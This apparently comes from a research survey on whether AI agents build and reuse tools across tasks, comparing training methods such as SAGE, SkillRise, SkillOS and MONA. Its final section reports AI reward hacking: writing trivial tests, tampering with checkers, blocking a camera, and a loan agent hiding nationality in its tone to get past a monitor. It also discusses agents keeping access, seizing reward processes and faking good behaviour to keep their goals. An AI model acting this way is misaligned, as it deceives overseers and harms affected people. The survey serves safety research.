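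On APEX-Agents, 80.1% of GPT-5.5's calls to tools saved from earlier tasks succeeded, compared with 86.2% for freshly written code. Without the calls whose arguments the tool rejected, little of this gap remains. Postmus argues that the effort of reuse depends on how many parameters the user has to set. That seems to apply here, because an agent that writes new code for each task doesn't have to remember what input an old script takes.

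### Mathematical libraries that went almost unused

Researchers had already found libraries with very little reuse. LEGO-Prover writes mathematical proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks them, and stores lemmas (small proven results) so that later proofs can use them. Its designers reported that it outperformed earlier systems and built a library of over 20,000 lemmas.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined the logs the designers released, which cover the final attempts at the problems the system solved. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6%, appeared in the prompts for those attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Because the system might have altered lemmas slightly before using them, the researchers also searched by name. That raised the number of reused lemmas to six, each reused once.

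TroVE writes Python functions for mathematics questions. It generates fifteen answers to each question and chooses the most common one. For five of the answers it ignores its library, for five it writes a new function, and for five it uses a function from the library. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 test questions, its final libraries held 15 functions. It reused two of them in correct answers, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

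Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then removed sharing to test whether it helped in some less visible way. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, so no lemma could pass between problems. On a sample of 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. In TroVE, they replaced the five answers that drew on the library with more answers of the other two kinds. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, including number theory (from 25.8% to 29.0%), and fell slightly in geometry. They conclude that the two systems' gains came mainly from correcting their own mistakes and from voting among many answers.

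The LEGO-Prover sample is very small, and both experiments used models that are now old and weak. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), ran LEGO-Prover with the somewhat stronger models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. The models sometimes used the lemmas in their prompts. With GPT-4o mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a lemma from the prompt word for word. But no lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two different problems.

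The follow-up also shows that a library can look better than it is when a comparison leaves out the cost of making it. With GPT-4o and 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, and a simpler method without a library solved 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, partly because the system was also writing and refining lemmas in the background. With nine attempts, which cost about the same as 50 with the simpler method, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%. With GPT-4o mini and equal budgets, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% and the simpler method solved 35.9%.

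These results leave open whether models can reuse what they write. After looking through TroVE's questions, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the questions were too diverse for reuse, and that standard Python libraries already covered what they had in common. If so, almost no future task would need any given tool, and almost nothing would be worth saving. If the same is true of LEGO-Prover's problems, it made sense to leave most of its lemmas unused, but the system had already used compute to generate them.

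### Defects in public skill files

A tool can also go unused because nobody can find it, or because it works only in the environment where its author wrote it. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 138,133 public skill files for such problems. An agent normally chooses a skill by the short description at the top of its file.

Their software found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files, but some defects were harmless, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading, which 44.3% of files did. Defects in the skill's description are more likely to prevent reuse, and 67.0% of files had at least one of these. Most often, the description didn't explain when an agent should use the skill.

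Zhang and colleagues used a keyword search over 20,000 skills to measure how defective descriptions affect retrieval. When they made the queries from the skills' own metadata, the search ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time if its description was sound and 82.6% if it was defective. If a tool needs five uses to break even, and the agent uses it only when it ranks first, it would need about 5.6 suitable tasks with a sound description and 6.1 with a defective one. When they made the queries only from names and file paths, the rates fell to 26.7% and 24.3%, and the same tool would need about 19 or 21 suitable tasks. How well the query matched the description therefore mattered far more than whether the description had a defect. An agent that reads the descriptions would probably do better than a keyword search, and defects might matter less.

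Other defects tie a skill to the environment it was written in, such as a path on the author's own computer or a command that exists on only one operating system. These portability defects appeared in 12.8% of the files that carried a marker of AI authorship and in 4.6% of the rest. The researchers suggest that many people solve a problem with an agent and then save the conversation as a skill. That would explain why so many files look like a record of one job, but the researchers didn't test the idea. They also went through 761 reports of problems with skills, filed on the GitHub pages of 12 agent platforms. Some were about skills that never activated, and others were about published skills that contained working access keys. The researchers didn't run agents on tasks with the skills, so the study doesn't show how often a defect makes a task fail.

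### What per-task rewards can explain

An agent trained on a per-task objective and penalized for using tokens should write tools that save tokens within the task, and use none to make them more general. The CUAWright files are consistent with this, since the agent ran three quarters of them at most once. But its scripts served only the task in which it wrote them, so even an agent that cared about later tasks would have had no reason to make them more general. Both kinds of agent would also reuse a script within a task whenever that saved tokens, and the fifteen extra clicks in the web console are equally in the interest of both.

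The tools that Mak and colleagues collected are mixed evidence on whether agents plan for reuse. The most popular scripts were general ones for reading documents and searching spreadsheets, which a strict per-task agent would build only if they saved more work within one task than they took to write. But the agents also wrote seven separate scripts for the same chat program, and since there were only two models, at least one must have written four or more. One would expect this from an agent that solves each problem as it arises, though many human programmers also prefer several small tools to one large one.

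Instructions probably explain much of the difference between these studies. Mak and colleagues encouraged reusable tools and got some. Xia and colleagues told their agent that tools needn't be general and required an editing tool, and it wrote about three tools per issue. In both studies the models had finished training, so rewards from these tasks could not have affected their behavior. Habits learned from human code may also contribute. Lu and colleagues regard their agent's tool-making as something capable models do of their own accord.

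Low reuse can also occur without a per-task objective. LEGO-Prover was built to accumulate a library over many problems, but it reused almost nothing. Agents with good reason to plan for later tasks would also have avoided most of the tools in Mak and colleagues' study, because those tools came with higher token use on average.

The two kinds of agent should behave differently only when a tool's break-even count is higher than the number of uses in one task and lower than the number in several. The 12,000-token tool in the running example meets this condition because it needs four uses to break even and each task offers two. None of these studies measured both the break-even count and the number of uses for the tools its agents wrote. The studies changed the prompts, workspace or library of an already trained model, and none varied the length of the training episode.

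A comparison between agents with and without memory of earlier tasks doesn't settle the question either. In *Learning from Repair Experience*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that repairs security flaws and keeps written notes from one repair to the next. They report that it outperformed Live-SWE-agent, which has no such memory, by 6.98% overall. But their agent stores advice, whereas Live-SWE-agent writes scripts, and it also retries unsolved problems in later rounds using notes on its earlier failures. Its advantage may come partly from these extra attempts, much as TroVE's came from voting.

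To isolate the effect of the episode boundary, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same library, prompt and token price, but base one copy's reward on a single task and the other's on several. If the copy rewarded over several tasks wrote more general tools and used them more often in later tasks, the longer episode would be the likely cause. Training on chains of tasks comes closer to this test than anything researchers have done with finished models.

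## Training agents on chains of tasks

Wang and colleagues developed a training method, SAGE, that moves the credit boundary from one task to two. They also trained versions with different rewards, and comparing these comes close to testing whether a longer episode makes agents write reusable tools.

### How a two-task rollout works

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. AppWorld's 750 tasks come in groups of three, called scenarios, with similar instructions but different simulated users. In one scenario, the first task is to text the user's parents and siblings who have no account with the payment app Venmo, and the second is to text the siblings and roommates who have no account.

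A rollout is one complete attempt at a chain of tasks. In SAGE it has five steps:

1. The agent starts the first of two tasks from one scenario with an empty library.
2. Instead of giving the apps one command at a time, it writes a Python function that combines several commands, and calls it immediately.
3. If the function runs without an error, it goes into the library. If it fails, the agent can repair it and try again.
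4. The agent starts the second task with the saved functions in its prompt. It can call them, change them or write new ones.
5. Automatic checks give each task a score between 0 and 1, from which the training program calculates two rewards.

In the Venmo scenario, an agent trained this way took 14 turns on the first task and wrote five functions. One took a relationship as input and found the matching contacts, so it worked for roommates as well as parents. The agent finished the second task in five turns by calling those five functions. Before this training, the same model had written a function that found only family members without Venmo. It had to write another for roommates, and it failed both tasks.

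Each of the eight rollouts for a chain keeps its own library, so a good function raises only that rollout's score on the second task. GRPO learns from the resulting difference in scores between rollouts, which a shared library would remove.

The prompt also contains instructions to make tools general by giving functions generic names, using parameters instead of fixed values, and defining functions instead of calling the apps directly. A general function in the library is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned to plan ahead from the reward.

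### The bonus for a function that the agent reuses

Let r¹ and r² be the scores on the two tasks, and let U be 1 if the agent uses a function from the first task in the second, and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,U$$

$$R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,U$$

Each bracketed term is 1 if the task succeeds completely and 0 otherwise. The first task earns an extra point if both tasks succeed and the second uses a function from the first. The second task earns an extra point if it succeeds using such a function. An agent that ends a task without writing any code gets a penalty of 1.

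In the Venmo rollout, the agent succeeded at both tasks and used saved functions in the second, so each task earned a reward of 2. If the agent had solved the second task from scratch, each would have earned 1. If it had used the functions but passed only 80% of the second task's checks, the rewards would have been 1 and 0.8. If the first task had scored 0.5 but produced a function that made the second succeed, the rewards would have been 0.5 and 2, with no bonus for writing the function.

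The bonus is as large as the reward for completing a task, and it doesn't depend on how much work the function saves. The agent gets the same bonus whether the function saves thousands of tokens or uses more than direct work would. Since the reward doesn't account for token use, the break-even count doesn't predict how many tools the agent will make.

### Results from the same starting point

The untrained model was bad at using a library, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 1,129 records of Claude 3.5 Sonnet using one to do the training tasks. They kept only records from scenarios where Claude completed at least the first two tasks, because a failure in the second often pointed to a bad function from the first. The model had thus imitated examples selected partly for useful tools before it earned any reward.

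The table compares SAGE with ordinary GRPO training on single tasks. A scenario counts as completed only if the agent completes all three of its tasks.

| Training and library | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed | Tokens generated per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 3,613 |
| Ordinary training from the fine-tuned model, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 1,284 |
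| SAGE, tested with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 1,937 |
| SAGE, tested with its library | 72.0% | 60.7% | 1,475 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the first and last rows, in which SAGE completes 8.9 points more scenarios with 59% fewer tokens. But the model in the first row never learned from Claude's examples. Compared with ordinary training from the same fine-tuned model, SAGE completes 9.5 points more scenarios but generates 15% more tokens. The fine-tuned model already generated only 1,340 tokens per task before any reinforcement learning, so imitating Claude seems to explain most of the 59% reduction.

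The library also explains only part of the improvement in success. Of the 9.5-point gain in scenario completion, 3.6 points remain when the library is empty, and the other 5.9 depend on reuse. The gain on individual tasks was also 5.9 points, but 5.3 of those remain without the library. The library barely changed how many tasks the agent completed, but it concentrated more of the successes in the same scenarios. That makes sense if a function that works in one task usually works in the next two.

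The test set has 168 tasks in 56 scenarios, so 5.9 points is only about three scenarios and 9.5 points is about five. Each figure is an average over three evaluations of one trained model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. On a harder set of 417 tasks, some involving apps that never appeared in training, SAGE completed 32.4% of scenarios, compared with 26.9% for ordinary training without the fine-tuning.

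The same table allows a rough estimate of the break-even count. Suppose the SAGE agent uses 1,937 tokens on the first task of a scenario, as it does with an empty library. To average 1,475 over three tasks, it must use about 1,244 on each of the other two. The model with ordinary training from the same start uses 1,284 on every task. SAGE's agent therefore uses 653 more tokens on the first task and saves 40 on each later one. At that rate it needs 17 reuses to break even, but a scenario offers only two. The margin of error on SAGE's average is 127 tokens, so the real break-even count could be much lower, or the agent might never break even. The figures also leave out the tokens that the agent reads, including the functions in its prompt.

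SAGE's extra successes roughly make up for its extra tokens. Dividing the tokens for three tasks by the share of scenarios completed gives about 7,300 tokens per completed scenario for SAGE and 7,500 for ordinary training from the same starting point. An operator would therefore choose SAGE for its reliability on related tasks rather than to save tokens.

### Longer credit or direct payment for reuse

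SAGE changes the first task's reward so that it depends on the second task and includes a specific bonus for reusing a function. To find out whether the bonus mattered, Wang and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model with two simpler rewards.

The outcome-based reward is just the score on each task:

$$R^1 = r^1, \qquad R^2 = r^2$$

The library still carries over from the first task to the second, but the score on the second task doesn't count toward the reward for the first. Training also compares first-task attempts only with one another. The objective is therefore per-task, even though the agent does the tasks in a chain.

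The chain-based reward adds a point to both tasks if both succeed, whether or not the agent reuses anything:

$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1], \qquad R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]$$

This moves the credit boundary to the end of the second task without paying for tools as such.

| Reward | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed | Steps per task | Tokens generated per task |
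|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 | 1,469 |
| Chain-based | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 | 1,361 |
| SAGE's bonus for reuse | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

Extending the credit alone raised scenario completion by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered task completion by 1.9 points. Adding SAGE's bonus to the outcome-based reward raised scenario completion by 5.3 points. Most of the gain seems to come from rewarding reuse directly, and little or none from the longer episode.

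An invented group of eight rollouts shows why. Three write a general function in the first task and reuse it in the second. Three write a function too narrow to reuse, but solve the second task from scratch. Two score only 0.5 on the first task. The table gives each first-task reward minus the group's average, which is what GRPO learns from:

| First-task attempts | Outcome-based | Chain-based | SAGE's bonus for reuse |
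|---|---|---|---|
| Three with a general function | +0.125 | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| Three with a narrow function | +0.125 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| Two that partly fail | −0.375 | −1.125 | −0.75 |

Neither of the simpler rewards separates the general functions from the narrow ones. With SAGE's bonus, training makes the narrow ones less likely, even though the attempts that produced them completed both tasks.

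Agents trained with the chain-based reward used saved functions even less than those trained on outcomes alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that early in training, when agents seldom reused anything, most pairs of successes involved no reuse, so the extra point reinforced working from scratch.

The argument that longer episodes favour tool-making assumes a penalty for effort, so the comparison doesn't refute it. Under the chain-based reward, a function is valuable only if the second task would have failed without it. With a penalty per token, the general function would also have raised the reward whenever it shortened the second task, and the first two rows of the example would have differed. To test the argument, researchers would need to rerun the outcome-based and chain-based versions with a token penalty.

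### Why three tasks did worse than two

A longer chain did not help Wang and colleagues' agent, although it gives a tool more chances to make up for the effort of building it. When trained on all three tasks of each scenario instead of two, the agent completed 54.8% of scenarios, down from 60.7%, and generated 2,585 tokens per task, up from 1,475. Task completion fell slightly, from 72.0% to 70.6%.

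Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that rewards are spread unevenly. Because the tasks are so similar, the agent writes most of the useful functions in the first one. It therefore gets most of its bonuses for writing functions there, and mainly gets bonuses for using them in later tasks. The second is that training becomes noisier. By the third task, the eight rollouts have built up quite different libraries, so a high score may reflect a good library more than good decisions in that task. GRPO still compares the scores as if the rollouts had started equal. Both explanations are plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't test them separately. The margins of error are also wide, at 4.2 points for scenarios in the longer chain.

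The three-task reward also doesn't increase when more than one later task reuses a task's functions. A task gets one point for writing functions if at least one later successful task uses them. The longer chain therefore gave the agent more chances to earn the same bonus, but no reason to put more effort into a function that would serve two later tasks instead of one.

Because of the end effect, the agent gets no reward for making tools in the last task of a chain, which is half the tasks in a two-task chain. During training on such chains, the library is always empty in the first task and usually stocked in the second, so the agent might learn to write tools carefully only when the library is empty. An operator who gave it a stocked library would then get few good new tools.

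Reuse was also close to certain. Both tasks came from the same scenario, and the functions went straight from the first into the prompt for the second, so the agent never had to predict whether a tool would be needed or search for it among many others. Wang and colleagues also tested the trained agent without scenario labels. When the system found earlier tasks by the wording of their instructions, the agent still completed 60.1% of scenarios, but tasks in a scenario share much of their wording, and some have identical instructions. When the system searched the functions themselves, the agent completed 56.0% of scenarios and 66.3% of individual tasks, the latter about five percentage points below its result with no library.

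Training on mixed chains, where only some tasks are followed by ones that can reuse their functions, would show whether agents can learn to recognize those tasks. SAGE's reward doesn't penalize writing a function that is never reused, so it gives agents no reason to avoid doing so.

### Systems that credit the tool but not its maker

Many newer systems combine reinforcement learning with a skill library, but some don't reward whatever makes the skills for later results. In *SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate teacher model writes the skills, partly from the agent's failures in validation tests. The agent trains with these skills and gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds at the current task and 0 if it fails. Later failures can prompt the teacher to write new skills, but neither model gets a reward for writing a good one.

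*SkillGraph* uses later results to revise its skills. The system counts how often it retrieves each skill and how often the agent then succeeds. It drops a skill if the agent succeeds less than 15% of the time after at least 20 uses, and it splits broad skills with mediocre records into narrower ones. This can improve a library over many tasks, much as deleting rules with no net benefit did in PRODIGY. But the agent's reward covers only the current task, and a teacher model again writes the skills.

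*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) leaves out later tasks in another way. It rewards successful behaviour that a shared dictionary of common action sequences can describe briefly. An agent can earn this reward by following a familiar routine, even if it has written no tool that it could call in a later task.

### Rewarding the writer with later results

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRise*, train one model on sequences of three related tasks and separate two kinds of work. The model solves a task, then rewrites a short document of advice for the next one. The document starts empty and is the only thing that passes between tasks. Solving a task earns only that task's score, while rewriting the document after task i earns

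$$G_i = \sum_{j=i+1}^{K} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j$$

where K is the number of tasks, r_j is the score on task j, and γ is a discount factor of 0.6. If both later tasks succeed, the first rewrite earns 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 and the second earns 0.6. The model doesn't rewrite the document after the last task, so there is no unrewarded writing.

Unlike SAGE, this method rewards advice only for improving later results, not for being reused. It also differs from the chain-based reward that did poorly in Wang and colleagues' tests, because later scores affect only the writing step. In their version, the extra point for two successes applied to everything the agent did in the first task, most of which had no bearing on the second. Longer episodes may work better when the training method can distinguish the decisions meant to help with later tasks.

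The results give some support to this. On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, a version that trained on the same sequences without writing any advice ended about three points lower in training reward, and ordinary GRPO ended more than six points lower. So roughly half of the advantage over GRPO remained even when nothing passed from one task to the next.

In tests on 128 new household tasks, the trained model succeeded on 83.6% when it did them in sequences of two and 87.5% in sequences of six. Lu and colleagues read this as evidence that advice improves as it accumulates, but the difference is only five tasks. The model succeeded on 85.9% in the main comparison, which appears to use first attempts with an empty document. If so, two-task sequences did no better than having no advice, and six-task sequences did only slightly better.

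Changing the discount factor γ had little effect. Training runs with γ at 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 finished within about a point of each other. At 0.3, success two tasks later has a weight of only 0.09, so the model seems to learn most of what it needs from the next task. That may be because the tasks come from one family, and advice that helps with the next task also helps with the one after. All these results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters. The method also needs labels showing which tasks belong together.

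*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the longest chains, with groups of ten related tasks for household chores and online shopping, and five to twelve for mathematics. One model, the executor, does the tasks. A second model, the curator, adds, revises and deletes written skills after each task, and only the curator is trained. Its reward is mainly the executor's average success from the second task onwards, with further terms for valid edits, for skills that a judge model rates well, and for keeping the skill library short.

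An unchanged executor can improve only through the skills it receives, which removes an ambiguity in SAGE's results. SAGE's training also made its agent better at the work itself, so the agent kept most of its improvement on individual tasks when its library was empty. On ALFWorld, an unchanged executor with 8 billion parameters succeeded on 47.9% of tasks alone, 53.1% with skills from an untrained curator, and 61.2% with skills from the trained one. With those skills it took an average of 18.9 actions, compared with 21.1 alone, not counting the curator's work.

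When Ouyang and colleagues trained the curator on random tasks instead of related ones, success fell to 57.3%. About half of the improvement over the untrained curator therefore depended on the tasks in the chain being related. The evidence for this is thin, because the drop was smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs of the full method, which was 4.6 points.

Ouyang and colleagues argue that short chains like SAGE's mostly teach a model to add skills, because a bad or outdated skill has little time to cause trouble. During training, their curator shifted from adding skills towards revising them, and deletions stayed rare. This fits their argument, but they compared related tasks with random ones and didn't compare long chains with short ones, so their test doesn't show that ten tasks were necessary.

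Longer chains also make it harder to tell which edit helped. In *SkillOS*, every edit in a ten-task rollout gets the same total reward, whether it is an excellent first skill, a useless fifth one, or an edit made after the tenth task, too late to affect any task in the group. Comparing many rollouts can still show which edits tend to help, but it takes more of them. For the household tasks alone, training took about three days on 16 high-end GPUs.

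Of these methods' rewards, the one for a short library comes closest to accounting for the burden of keeping tools. Its weight is only 0.05, and removing it lowered success from 61.2% to 60.0%. *EASE* (2026) includes a similar term and also scores its curator on results from the second task onwards. It trains the curator with several executors so that the curator can learn to write different skills for agents with different habits. *Evolving-RL* (2026) instead trains writing and using skills together, and rewards writing according to how well the skills transfer.

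## Risks that grow with longer episodes

An agent that earns credit for later tasks has a reason to do anything that raises its scores on them, whether that is writing a good tool or tampering with the automatic checker that scores its work. The break-even formula applies to both. Suppose, using the figures from the running example, that finding a way to make the checker accept unfinished work takes 12,000 tokens and then saves 3,000 tokens on each piece of work. With two pieces of work per task, tampering leaves the agent 6,000 tokens worse off in a one-task episode and 6,000 better off in a three-task episode.

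Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call it multi-step if it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Tampering with the checker now to save work later fits that description. A hack that works in a single step doesn't need a longer episode.

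### Credit, running time and stored files

Lengthening an episode often changes three things at once: training uses rewards from later tasks to evaluate earlier choices, the agent runs for longer, and its files last from one task to the next. Each can happen without the others. For example, an operator can let a trained model run overnight without changing what its training rewarded.

Access and resources are more valuable to an agent when its episodes are longer. A password or an unspent budget is worth keeping only while it can still raise the agent's reward, so an agent whose episode ends with each task has no reason to keep either afterward. Carlsmith describes the extreme case of a reward-seeking model whose episodes last a month. Such a model would have a reason to support an attempt to seize control of the process that assigns rewards, as long as the attempt increased its reward within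 the month.

Longer episodes make oversight harder mainly because the agent runs for longer. Farquhar and colleagues note that longer tasks give an agent more courses of action, more chances to tamper with its overseers' tools, and more ways to reach situations that people don't know well. Crediting actions for results further in the future also gives the agent a reason to exploit whatever its overseers miss.

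| Risk | Effect of longer credit | Effect of longer running time | Effect of stored files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a reward hack for later | Creates the incentive | Allows more steps of preparation | Let preparation in one task serve another |
| Keeping access or resources | Raises their value | Gives more chances to acquire them | Keep them available |
| Behaviour that overseers miss | Rewards getting past their checks | Gives them more to review | Hide causes in earlier tasks |
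| Goals that reach past the episode | Probably makes them more likely | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Faulty tools | Encourages general tools and reuse | Allows more uses | Carry the fault to later tasks |

### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of credit separately. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains an agent to choose the action with the highest reward at the present step:

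$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here s is the agent's situation, a is an action, and r^I is the immediate reward. The approval term, r^A, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next, like the code reviewer who gives a parser extra points because it looks reusable. The agent can still learn to take actions with later benefits, but only if the overseer expects those benefits.

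"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from later steps could affect the training of earlier choices.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and was then rewarded for writing code that passed them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a problem that required a function to remove repeated neighbours from a list, the agent wrote tests that supplied an empty list and expected an empty list back, then wrote a function that always returned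 an empty list.

That agent earned high rewards, but its code did badly on good tests it had not seen. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code. A trivial test and a thorough one score the same at the first step if both are correct, so without credit from the second step, training did not reward trivial tests more than thorough ones. The MONA agent did try trivial tests during training, so it had the chance to learn to exploit them.

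These tests are the closest thing in the study to a tool. The agent writes them in one step and benefits from them in the next, as it would from a parser, but they help it by lowering the standard its work must meet.

The second environment was a simulated loan office. The agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

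With ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality in the tone of its summary, which got past the monitor. For a Welsh teacher earning slightly more than she spent, it described a very low ratio of debt to income. For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor found almost nothing to penalize, yet the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The same change had no effect on the MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

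Both agents faced the same monitor and penalties, but only the agent that received credit across both steps learned to send a hidden message. Farquhar and colleagues advise against combining a monitor's penalty with credit over the whole episode unless the designer is willing to accept hidden reasoning.

### How the hack appears as the horizon grows

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer horizons. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step that doesn't put one in loses 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put two boxes in the hole and collect twice the reward.

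Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's optimal behaviour for horizons of up to 50 steps. With good approval and a horizon of one step, it pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, they found horizons at which it usually did the task without blocking the camera.

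*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, gives figures for a version that trains a neural network. In the data released with the original study, ordinary training ended with the agent blocking the camera 91.5% of the time and doing the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

Those figures depend on approval calculated from a known good strategy, which nobody has for a real task. Heath therefore trained two models to predict the approval instead. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, the other estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack, and Heath used the difference as the approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

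Heath attributes the failures to too little training, which is plausible because this run had 1,536 steps and the original study had about a million. Too little training would also make the absence of hacking hard to interpret. Blocking the camera and scoring twice takes more skill than scoring once, so an agent that can seldom score once would seldom manage the hack either.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

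The extra reward that MONA gave up in the first two environments came from useless code and forbidden information, so losing it did no real harm. MONA does harm performance when a good plan looks wrong to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved the move, so a MONA agent probably wouldn't have learned it. An overseer would likewise undervalue a tool whose later uses nobody had foreseen.

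How much performance MONA gives up depends on the overseer's approval. If the overseer could perfectly judge the future value of every action, MONA would find the best possible strategy. If the overseer's estimates instead reflect what some expert would go on to achieve, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for future systems whose plans people can't follow. They don't recommend it for today's systems, whose failures they think developers can usually detect and correct.

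The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In one variant of the loan test, a separate frozen model made the decision from each summary, and the result of that decision set the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to use the tone of its summaries to steer the frozen model's decisions by nationality. The hack returned even though the agent still received credit for only one step, because the approval now depended on the outcome.

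MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take one step. In the programming environment, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action under review. According to a proof in the paper, the method removes the incentive to control states and rewards after the present step.

Even so, shorter credit doesn't guarantee safer behaviour, and longer credit doesn't always earn more. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a choice between two paths:

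| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Down | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent credited for one step or for all three goes up. An agent credited for two steps compares −9 for going up with 9 for going down, so it goes down, which is much worse over all three steps. Similarly, an agent credited for only a few steps can stumble into a long hack if preparing it happens to earn reward early. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training an agent to search for such hacks. Tests at one episode length may therefore fail to predict what happens at another.

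### Goals that reach past the episode

So far we have assumed that the agent's goals stay within its episode. Carlsmith asks whether training on long episodes could produce an agent that cares about what happens after the episode ends. Such an agent might behave well during training to keep its goals from being changed, then act on them when training is over.

Training does not directly reward a model for giving up reward within its episode for the sake of the distant future. A model that does so receives less reward, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month.

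Carlsmith thinks long episodes make an agent somewhat more likely to develop goals that reach past the episode. Training on long episodes gives the agent practice in reasoning about distant consequences and makes it better at predicting them. A goal that reaches past the episode could then use habits the agent already has, so training would have less to build. He also has an intuition, which he calls very hazy, that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He sees no clear reason why "five minutes" would be simpler for a model to learn than "a month".

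Short episodes don't rule out long-term goals. A company that wants an agent to maximize next year's profit can't wait a year to give each reward, so it might reward short pieces of work that a supervisor thinks will lead to profit. If that succeeds, the agent may come to care about profit itself, which comes long after the episode ends. Carlsmith thinks this could even be riskier in one respect, because a supervisor who only predicts results may not notice that a plan would also do serious harm, and training could then give the agent the wrong long-term goal by accident.

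Ordinary safety training is somewhat similar. Carlsmith notes that developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years, although the training episode may last only one conversation.

Carlsmith also argues that people can often get long-term work from an agent that cares only about immediate reward. His example is a plan to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year. A person who can't write such a plan might still recognise a good next step, and could reward the agent for proposing one. This depends on the person's judgement, as MONA does, and it fails if the agent can make bad steps look good. He accepts several other objections, including that developers may not be able to control which goals a model acquires, and that someone could easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a long-term one.

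Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the MONA paper, is more sceptical about goals that reach past the episode. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said developers won't run reinforcement learning over year-long stretches of work, and might manage "a week or a month at most". By default, he expects agents to learn to take whatever opportunities they find to score well by the end of that period, including reward hacking. On this view, lengthening an episode from one task to several mostly makes hacks within those tasks worth more. Carlsmith gives plausible reasons for expecting more than that, but no experiment described here tests them.

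### Selection between training runs

An outer training loop can also favour behaviour that pays off after the credit period, as Krueger and colleagues found in prisoner's dilemma experiments. The effect grew when the loop more often replaced the weakest learners with copies of the strongest.

Their other main experiment, a simulated news service, shows how this could cause harm. The service's program learns to predict which articles people will click. Showing a user an article increases that user's interest in the topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. The program can therefore improve its accuracy by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had designed the simulation so that users would change in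 any case, but the outer loop increased the change even though the measure of success stayed the same.

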